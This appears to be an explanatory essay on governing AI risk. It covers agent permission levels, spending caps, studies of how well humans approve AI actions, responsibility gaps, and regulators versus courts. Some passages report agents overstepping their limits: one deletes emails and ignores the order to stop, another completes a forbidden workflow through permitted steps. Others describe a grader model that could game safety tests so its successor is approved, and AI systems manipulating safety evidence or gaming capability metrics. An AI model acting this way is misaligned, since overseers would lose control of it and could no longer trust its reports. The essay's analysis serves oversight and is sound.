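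Raising the penalty would give the director a reason to hide errors or to define "serious" very narrowly. It would also build outcome bias into her contract by making her pay depend partly on luck. A good director would lose her bonus in one year out of 60 through no fault of her own, while most reckless directors would keep theirs as long as their systems happened to work.

A director whose bonus depended on a year without errors would have little reason to fix the worst systems. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. Cutting errors from six a year to five would spare one borrower, as would cutting them from one to zero. But the first cut would raise the chance of a year without errors only from 0.2% to 0.7%, while the second would raise it from 37% to 100%.

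The bank could instead reward the quality of the decision. Before anyone knows how the year will turn out, a reviewer outside the lending team could judge whether the director reported the uncertainty, considered the alternatives and set sensible triggers. She should earn as much for a well-argued refusal to launch as for a well-argued approval. The bank can also hold back part of her bonus for a few years and cancel it if she ignored a trigger or hid an error, both of which she controls. British regulators already require large banks to defer part of their senior staff's bonuses and to be able to reduce or reclaim them.

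These measures won't remove the pressure completely, because a successful launch can also bring promotion, while turning a system down rarely brings recognition. The Harris Poll surveyed more than 500 chief executives in early 2025 for Dataiku, which sells AI software, and 74% said they could lose their jobs within two years if they didn't deliver measurable business gains from AI. Dataiku benefits from making executives feel this urgency, so the figure may be too high. But a chief executive who feels that way is likely to pass the pressure on to the director, so someone without a stake in the launch should count the errors and have the power to stop the system at the sixth error.

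## Delegating authority to an AI system

An executive who accepts a failure rate has decided how much harm a system may cause. If the system can act without waiting for a person, someone must also decide what it may do. Delegation is permission to perform specified tasks under specified conditions and limits, which together form the system's operating envelope.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints and refund customers. The shop's payment system would let the agent refund any order, including ones worth thousands of dollars, but the shop permits it to refund only up to $200 on recent orders. The head of customer service has accepted that some of the money will go to people who aren't entitled to it.

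What the agent can do, what it is authorised to do and who accepted the risk can each change without the others. An engineer might mistakenly give the agent access to gift cards that nobody authorised it to issue. If the head of customer service accepted the risk and then leaves, the agent will keep refunding customers.

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding how to deploy AI agents, requires three things: evidence that the technology works; permission under law, contracts and company policy; and an accountable decision to accept the residual risk. None of these can substitute for another.

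### Five levels of independence

AI-GRACE summarises how much independence an organisation has authorised in five levels. The last column applies them to the shop.

| Level | Name | What the system may do | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assist | Find, summarise and present information, without recommending a course of action | Show an employee the order and the returns policy |
| 1 | Recommend | Analyse and recommend, while a person decides and acts | Suggest an $80 refund, which an employee issues |
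| 2 | Act with approval | Take a consequential action once a person has approved it | Prepare the refund and issue it after an employee agrees |
| 3 | Bounded autonomous | Carry out a defined class of actions without individual approval, and escalate at set boundaries | Issue refunds of up to $200 and pass larger ones to an employee |
| 4 | High-authority autonomous | Coordinate broader tasks under supervision, still within limits | Handle refunds, reorder stock and book couriers within a budget |

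The envelope holds the agent's actual permissions, including which accounts, data and tools it may use, how much it may spend, how long the permission lasts, and what should make it stop or ask. The level is only a label, and Cuneo and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of risk. A level 1 system that recommends cancer treatments could do far more harm than a level 3 system that books meeting rooms.

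The main example is a fictional bank whose assistant explains bills and arranges payments. The assistant can read the client's accounts without asking, but the client must approve every payment, which puts the assistant at level 2. Each approval covers one payee, amount, currency and date, and the payment service rejects the payment if any of these changes afterwards. The bank might later let the assistant trade investments within a mandate, at level 3, but only after a separate decision. At level 4, the assistant would also need combined limits, so that a trade couldn't use up money set aside for a bill.

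Cuneo and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their method leads to better decisions, and an example based on an invented bank can't show that it does. The levels are still useful because they distinguish between the last three rows, any of which could be described as "the agent handles refunds."

### How Singapore divides the same problem

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official advice to companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), splits an agent's power into its action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow, and autonomy is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. A coding agent that can search every file to diagnose a fault, but can't change any of them, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space.

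AI-GRACE's levels mostly track how autonomous a system is, while the envelope defines which actions it may take. An agent that can refund $5 and one that can refund $5,000 could both be level 3, so an executive who approved "level 3" without reading the envelope wouldn't know how much the agent could refund.

IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement. A person may approve every action, approve significant steps, approve only critical steps, or observe and perhaps audit the results later. This scale makes finer distinctions than AI-GRACE between agents that act, while AI-GRACE has extra levels for systems that only inform or recommend.

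IMDA recommends that an agent's permissions be narrow, limited to a period or session, and not transferable to another agent. As a rule of thumb, employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. If the agent attempts a new kind of action, or the person who approves its actions can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default. IMDA also prefers to build limits into software rather than write them in a prompt, because a model can ignore or lose track of an instruction.

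One of its examples is Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle requests to its IT department. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It diagnoses another 30% but waits for an engineer to approve the fix. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

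In July 2026 Singapore's central bank proposed a more automatic approach for financial firms, called SAFR, in which software checks each action just before the AI agent takes it. The software can approve the action, reject it, send it to a person, or allow it but flag it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. By October the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

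### Why a $200 limit allows a $1 million day

Suppose a fault, or a fraud that customers share online, makes the shop's agent issue 5,000 refunds in a day at the maximum amount:

$200 × 5,000 = $1,000,000

Every refund is within the agent's limit. In general,

greatest possible loss = limit per action × actions per day × days until someone stops it

so if nobody looks until the end of a three-day weekend, the shop could lose $3 million. The same $200 limit is much safer for a human employee, who might handle 60 refunds a day and could therefore lose at most $12,000. A shop that copies the limit from its staff handbook gives the agent more than 80 times as much authority.

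If the shop normally issues 300 refunds a day averaging $60, it pays out about $18,000 a day. A total cap of $30,000 a day leaves room for busy days and reduces the largest possible daily loss from $1 million. All copies of the agent must share the cap, because ten copies with separate caps could still lose $300,000. The shop also needs a limit on each customer's total refunds, or someone could split a $900 claim into five refunds of $180.

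A daily cap on the refunds an AI agent can issue will sometimes block legitimate ones, for example after a product recall. The agent could alert a manager when the total reaches $24,000, before it hits the cap, so that there is time to find out why it is high. The manager can raise the cap for the day if she has the authority to accept the extra exposure. If she doesn't answer, the cap should stay where it is.

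Even with the daily cap, a permission with no expiry date would expose the shop to nearly $11 million over a year. A 30-day permission limits the exposure to $900,000, and someone has to review the results before renewing it. Terminal 3, another of IMDA's examples, uses expiring permissions for an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a new authorisation that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

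**Revocation.** At 5,000 refunds a day, the agent issues about 3.5 a minute, so it could pay out another $20,800 if an employee needs half an hour to work out how to stop it. The shop should be able to cancel the agent's access at the payment system, along with any queued refunds and the access of any other agents working for that agent. Telling the agent to stop may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

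Companies ask people to approve an agent's actions partly because spending caps don't catch harms that are harder to add up than money. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what went into the file.

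### How well people check what they approve

Hossain and colleagues tested such approvals by asking 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The volunteers saw one of four kinds of approval prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
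| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Giving them more information greatly reduced unsafe approvals. Organising that information around the consequence may have reduced them further, but the experiment was too small to be sure. The adjusted estimate ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

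Yan studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

Another group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked about 20 points less. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they tended to say yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

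Yan's result needs some caution. Some later participants could only join the group with rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random, and no real money or messages were at stake. Some of the overreach was also fairly harmless. For example, most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would probably welcome. But even without that action, the people who had to approve each action individually let through about 32% of the other overreaching actions.

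People may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last.

The rise in approval of AI-written code looks at least partly like fading attention. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule out that the AI-written code had improved, which would have made approving more of it reasonable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

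Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Without automatic approval, a user could have to answer hundreds of approval prompts in a session.

Even an expert who can find the right answer alone may miss it after seeing a wrong suggestion from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real product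 should be wrong less often, so these figures don't carry over directly to hospitals.

This tendency to over-trust automated advice is called automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study in which correct AI advice greatly improved the decisions of 223 health professionals, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Extra effort can also deter people from correcting an AI's mistakes, as it did in an experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

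### When review adds protection

The shop could have its staff check all 5,000 refunds. Suppose 50 of them are wrong, and the staff do as well as the volunteers with the best prompt. At 33 seconds each, the checks would take 46 hours of work a day. The staff would approve about 12 of the wrong refunds and refuse about 700 of the 4,950 legitimate ones.

The real numbers would differ because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. People who rarely see a bad request will probably approve more of everything, including both honest and fraudulent refunds. Either way, the shop would pay about six people a day to catch at most a few dozen bad refunds.

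The shop would do better to let software enforce the fixed limits and send a person only the 100 most unusual requests. At the same speed, these would take under an hour, so the reviewer would have time to slow down and phone some of the customers. Review adds most when requests are few, when the action can't be undone, and when the reviewer can find information the system lacks. It is therefore much more useful for the deletion of a customer database than for a password reset, which anyone can reverse.

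The reviewer also needs to be able to overrule the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for this. Reviewers should know they may overrule the system, practise on cases where it is known to be wrong, and have the relevant information when they decide. Overruling it also shouldn't damage their careers, which rules out judging them mainly by how many requests they clear in an hour.

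IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate could mean that the agent is good or that the reviewers have stopped looking. To tell the difference, the shop can slip known bad requests into the queue. If the staff catch 45 out of 60, their miss rate is about 25%, with a plausible range of 15% to 38% given the small sample. Whoever accepts the residual risk should use that miss rate instead of assuming that human reviewers catch everything.

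### The responsibility gap

Suppose the shop's agent learns from its customers' reactions. People who write in poor English rarely complain when it turns them down, so it starts turning them down more often, even though no engineer wrote this rule and no manager expected it.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that in cases like this there may be nobody to blame. The argument runs roughly as follows:

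1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over what caused it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. A machine that learns in use follows rules that its makers did not write and that change with experience.
3. Its makers and operators therefore can't predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. The machine can't deserve blame either.
5. So for some of the harm these machines cause, nobody deserves blame.

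Few people dispute the fourth premise. Bonderud's *AI decision-making* quotes a 1979 IBM training manual, which said that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic and that society would have to face the gap.

The most common reply is that people can control whether they deploy the machine. The head of customer service couldn't predict that the agent would refuse a particular person, but she chose to use an agent that learns from complaints, and she could have compared refusals across groups of customers or left refusals to her staff. Similarly, someone can decide not to light fireworks in a dry forest without knowing which spark would start a fire. The third premise is therefore true of particular actions, but it doesn't show that nobody controlled the risk.

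Matthias could answer that the head of customer service might have tested the agent thoroughly, set sensible limits and still been unlucky. Blaming her would then seem unfair, but the same can happen with ordinary machines. If a well-maintained lorry's brakes fail, there may be nobody to blame, and few people would call that a new moral problem.

When employees handled the refunds, some of the unfair refusals were somebody's fault. The argument does seem right that if a carefully approved agent replaces those employees, a larger share of the harm may be nobody's fault, even if there is less harm overall. Customers may reasonably feel they have lost something, particularly if the shop refuses to compensate them because nobody is at fault.

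Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that people use the term "responsibility gap" for four distinct problems. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain a system's decision to the person it affected, or no official who can answer for it to the public. The people who build and run the system may also not know what they are supposed to do to prevent harm.

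Matthias's argument is mainly about blame, and the other problems are easier to solve. The shop can log the agent's decisions so that an employee can explain a refusal, and assign someone to compare refusals across groups. A named executive who has accepted the risk can then answer for the service. The shop can do all this without settling who, if anyone, deserves blame for a particular refusal.

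### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had very little control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called this person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

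On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software kept changing how it classified her, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second to avoid false alarms, and had disabled the vehicle's own automatic braking while the software was driving. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

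The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

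Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because watching the road was her job and she wasn't doing it. But managers at Uber had decided how the car would brake and how many people would sit in it. Their choices made safety depend heavily on the last safeguard, which was one person staying alert for hours beside a machine that usually didn't need help. Psychologists had known for decades that people are bad at this.

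Employees who must approve a refund every 33 seconds are likewise the obvious people to blame after a large fraud, because their names are on the approvals, even if anyone working at that speed would have missed it. The executive who set the pace should answer for the bad refunds that a reasonably careful reviewer would miss at that pace. The reviewers should answer for neglecting their job, for example by approving requests without opening them.

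### When an AI system supplies the evidence for approval

Companies can also delegate part of the approval process to an AI system, which can write safety tests, grade the results, search the logs and draft the report that the executive reads. The system may be assessing itself or its successor.

AI-GRACE doesn't allow an agent to expand its own permissions at any level. But a system that produces the evidence for its next approval can influence its permissions indirectly. This can happen even without harmful intent, because a model that grades its successor may share its blind spots.

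Suppose an AI grader reads 3,000 test transcripts and finds nothing harmful. Let c be the share of harmful transcripts that the grader would catch. If the system's true failure rate is p, the grader detects failures at a rate of p × c, so by the rule of three

p is below about 3 ÷ (3,000 × c)

The bound is 0.11% if the grader catches 90% of harmful transcripts and 1% if it catches 10%. If the grader catches none, the company learns nothing from the clean result.

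The company can estimate c by planting harmful transcripts, as the shop did with bad refund requests. This works if the grader's mistakes are honest. But a grader that was trying to get its successor approved could flag the planted transcripts it recognised and ignore the real ones, and the company would then greatly overestimate c. As a check, people could read 300 randomly chosen transcripts. If they found nothing harmful, the bound would be no tighter than 1%, but it wouldn't depend on the grader.

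Once models can largely automate research or dramatically speed it up, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might also be very good at deception. Anthropic's policy therefore recommends that analyses of threats from AI at that stage meet "very high evidentiary standards" and carefully consider the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

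This is on the industry-wide list that Anthropic won't commit to following alone, and the policy doesn't define a very high standard. Yet the situation may be close, given what Anthropic told investors in November about AI-driven research. The company's own plans include central logs of all critical AI development work, but it intends to use AI to search them for problems. This makes sense because there would be too many records for people to read, but it raises the same question about the AI that searches them.

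AI systems can find faults that people miss, so rejecting all AI-produced evidence would be a mistake. An approver should need much less independent support for an AI's report of a dangerous fault than for its report that it found nothing. Engineers can check a reported fault by reproducing it, but when the AI finds nothing, they have to trust its search.

She can also ask for records that the system under review can't edit. AI-GRACE separates an agent's account of what it did from the authoritative record, so a "payment sent" message doesn't count until the bank's records confirm it. The model's written reasoning isn't a substitute for those records, since IMDA cautions that it may not faithfully explain what the model did.

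Before signing, the approver should ask how strong the case for safety is without any evidence that depends on trusting an AI system. If the remaining evidence supports only level 2, the system should stay there until people have gathered more.

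## Regulators before launch and courts after harm

The company that builds a frontier AI model usually decides whether it is safe enough, though people outside the company bear part of the risk. Even an executive who gathers independent evidence, records the risk and takes responsibility for it is deciding for people who never authorized her to do so. Outsiders can intervene before launch, through a regulator or an auditor, or afterwards, through the courts.

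### Whether a developer should decide alone

Unlike a patient who accepts an operation's risks in return for its benefits, someone who loses their savings in an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to the model's risks. A developer can't ask everyone for consent, so the usual substitute is a public body that answers to voters. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that decisions to deploy the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", though they didn't yet know how to design it.

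Developers also have a conflict of interest, even when they are honest. Suppose a launch would earn a company $300 million and benefit its customers by another $100 million, but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, which exceeds the total benefit of $400 million, so the launch is a bad idea overall. But a company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss is only $200 million, so it can expect to gain $100 million by launching.

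The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent when a company couldn't pay for all the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue. He argued that regulation works badly when the company knows much more about the risk than the regulator or when the rules are expensive to run. Frontier AI raises both sets of problems, which is a large part of why people disagree about whether to rely on regulators or courts.

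Defenders of self-approval argue that the people who understand a new model best usually work for its developer, and that having an official read their report may delay approval by months without adding insight. This is a good reason to let the engineers do the testing, but a weaker reason to let their employer decide how much risk the public should bear, because that doesn't follow from knowing how the model behaves.

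Critics of pre-launch approval also argue that it is too slow. If a review takes six months and a company releases a model every two months, newer models will be out before officials finish reviewing the first. A regulator can reduce the problem by approving a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, but only if the developer can say what it will change.

Regulators can also err by delaying too long, because an official will probably face an inquiry for approving a product that kills people but probably not for delaying one that would have saved lives. By Waymo's figures, a regulator who kept its cars off the road until their safety was certain would have allowed about 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths, involving people who wouldn't have consented to the delay.

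Both sides therefore have a predictable bias, and who should decide depends partly on how large and how reversible the harm could be. If a cautious regulator delays a safer car, more people die. But if the worst outcome is a disaster that bankrupts the company and leaves most victims uncompensated, it seems wrong to let the company decide, because its losses are capped.

### Who can stop a launch

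| Form of check | Who can stop the launch | What outsiders can do later | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | A public authority | Suspend or withdraw permission | Driverless cars in Britain |
| Self-certification | The maker | Order a recall | Car safety standards in the United States |
| Published framework | The developer | Fine a developer that breaks its own rules | California and New York |
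| Audit | Usually the developer | Use the findings to press for changes | Illinois |
| Outside review | The developer | Criticise the decision in public | Anthropic's Risk Reports |

Prior authorisation is the only check that lets an outsider block a deployment. The other checks make a bad decision more costly or embarrassing, so they depend on somebody finding out about it in time.

Self-certification can still be demanding, because the maker has to commit to a specific claim and officials can act if it is false. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and a regulator can order a recall if the cars don't. The EU's AI Act likewise lets most providers of hiring software assess their own compliance.

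### Britain's driverless car permits

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car doesn't legally count as self-driving until the transport secretary authorises it. The car must be able to drive itself "safely and legally". Ministers must publish safety principles that aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter benchmark than the average driver. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall.

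Each car needs an authorised self-driving entity, a company with enough money and competence to answer for how it drives. The company must ensure that the car keeps passing the test, so it is responsible for a bad software update even if the original authorisation was sound. The person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, which protects the person most likely to be blamed unfairly.

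The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and can fine the company. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information is a crime, and a more serious offence applies in cases that involve death or serious injury. This partly addresses the knowledge gap between company and regulator, because a company that hides what it knows risks prosecution.

The government has been aiming to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet on how long authorisation takes. Cars are also an easy case, because crashes can be counted and compared with good records of human driving. There is no such count or baseline for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

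### Europe's code on who owns a risk

For general-purpose models, the EU relies on duties and fines instead of permits. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have had safety duties since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

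A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its rules on responsibility divide the work within a company:

- A board committee, or independent board members, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- The executives who run research and products own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, who must not run research or product development, supports and monitors them.
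- Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the process works, with outside help where appropriate.

This goes well beyond most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues scored. Anthropic, for example, would probably need someone other than its Responsible Scaling Officer to do the monitoring, because that officer helps direct research.

A company that signs the code sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model around the time of release and normally lets independent evaluators test the model, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. The Commission can later require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. This is a serious power over a hosted chatbot, but it is nearly useless once thousands of people have downloaded the model's weights.

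### The American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

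A developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. Making promises enforceable is useful, but it gives companies a reason to promise little, because a specific rule, such as a veto for the safety team, is much easier to break than a promise of "holistic judgement".

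New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law. Both contain the same statement that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

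The new version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. It cuts the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company just above the threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a first fine would cost it less than a day's revenue. An EU fine of 3% could cost the same company 11 days' revenue, or more if the €15 million alternative were larger.

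New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident, but the final law dropped an earlier requirement for third-party audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The state could still tighten its rules without another vote, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write them (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

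Illinois kept the audits in SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, the law will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. Annual audits will miss models that companies release and retire between audits, so they are probably most useful for checking how a company makes decisions.

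### Auditors that the company pays

The federal government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" built around independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

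The companies have since agreed that by 31 December each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they will set minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Vellante (2026) writes in *The AI control gap* that the accord also doesn't create a public authority with guaranteed access and the power to impose penalties. Matt Calkins, a software executive whom Vellante interviewed, compares AI companies with banks and power plants. Governments require banks and power plants to be careful beforehand, and don't simply rely on lawsuits after a meltdown.

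An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to please it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was often higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

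The effect might be smaller for AI, because a safety argument is harder to recheck than a smokestack. But the six companies could adopt the fix without any new science, by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

### How outsiders review Anthropic's reports

Organisations that review Anthropic's Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in the company, and their reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff. They should also not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewer, and since April 2026 it can also request a review itself, according to Anthropic's policy page.

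The reviewers see the whole report except for anything Anthropic must legally withhold. The company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and whether the public redactions are fair. Apart from confidential details, they can publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

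The policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, and its conflicting statements in November leave it unclear whether the next report will qualify.

Timing is a bigger weakness, because outside reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. By then people may have been using the models for months. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board sees the report, and calls the arrangement an experiment. It also commissions a roughly annual check on whether it followed its own procedures, but that check doesn't cover whether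 its decisions were right.

Even a reviewer with good access may be unable to publish its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, and METR had the right to say where the redactions mattered, but readers still can't check the reasoning themselves.

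Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will verify safety practices and report incidents. They should find problems sooner than someone reading a finished report, but whether they can stop anything will still depend on how executives respond.

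### A shared limit on capability

Reviewing one company does not restrain its rivals. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI argues that cautious companies would fall behind without shared limits, and says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

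The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If p is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is called the pretraining loss. Unlike most benchmarks, perplexity hasn't become obsolete as models have improved.

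Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

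His second objection is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse while keeping the model just as capable. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

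Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming such a limit. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to some correct fragments, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also worry about an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better training methods, leave them unused under the limit, and then advance rapidly when it loosens. They still think the limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party enforced it.

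No such third party exists yet. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Until someone settles those points, each developer would still be approving its own systems, although against a number its rivals can see.

### The chatbot that promised a refund

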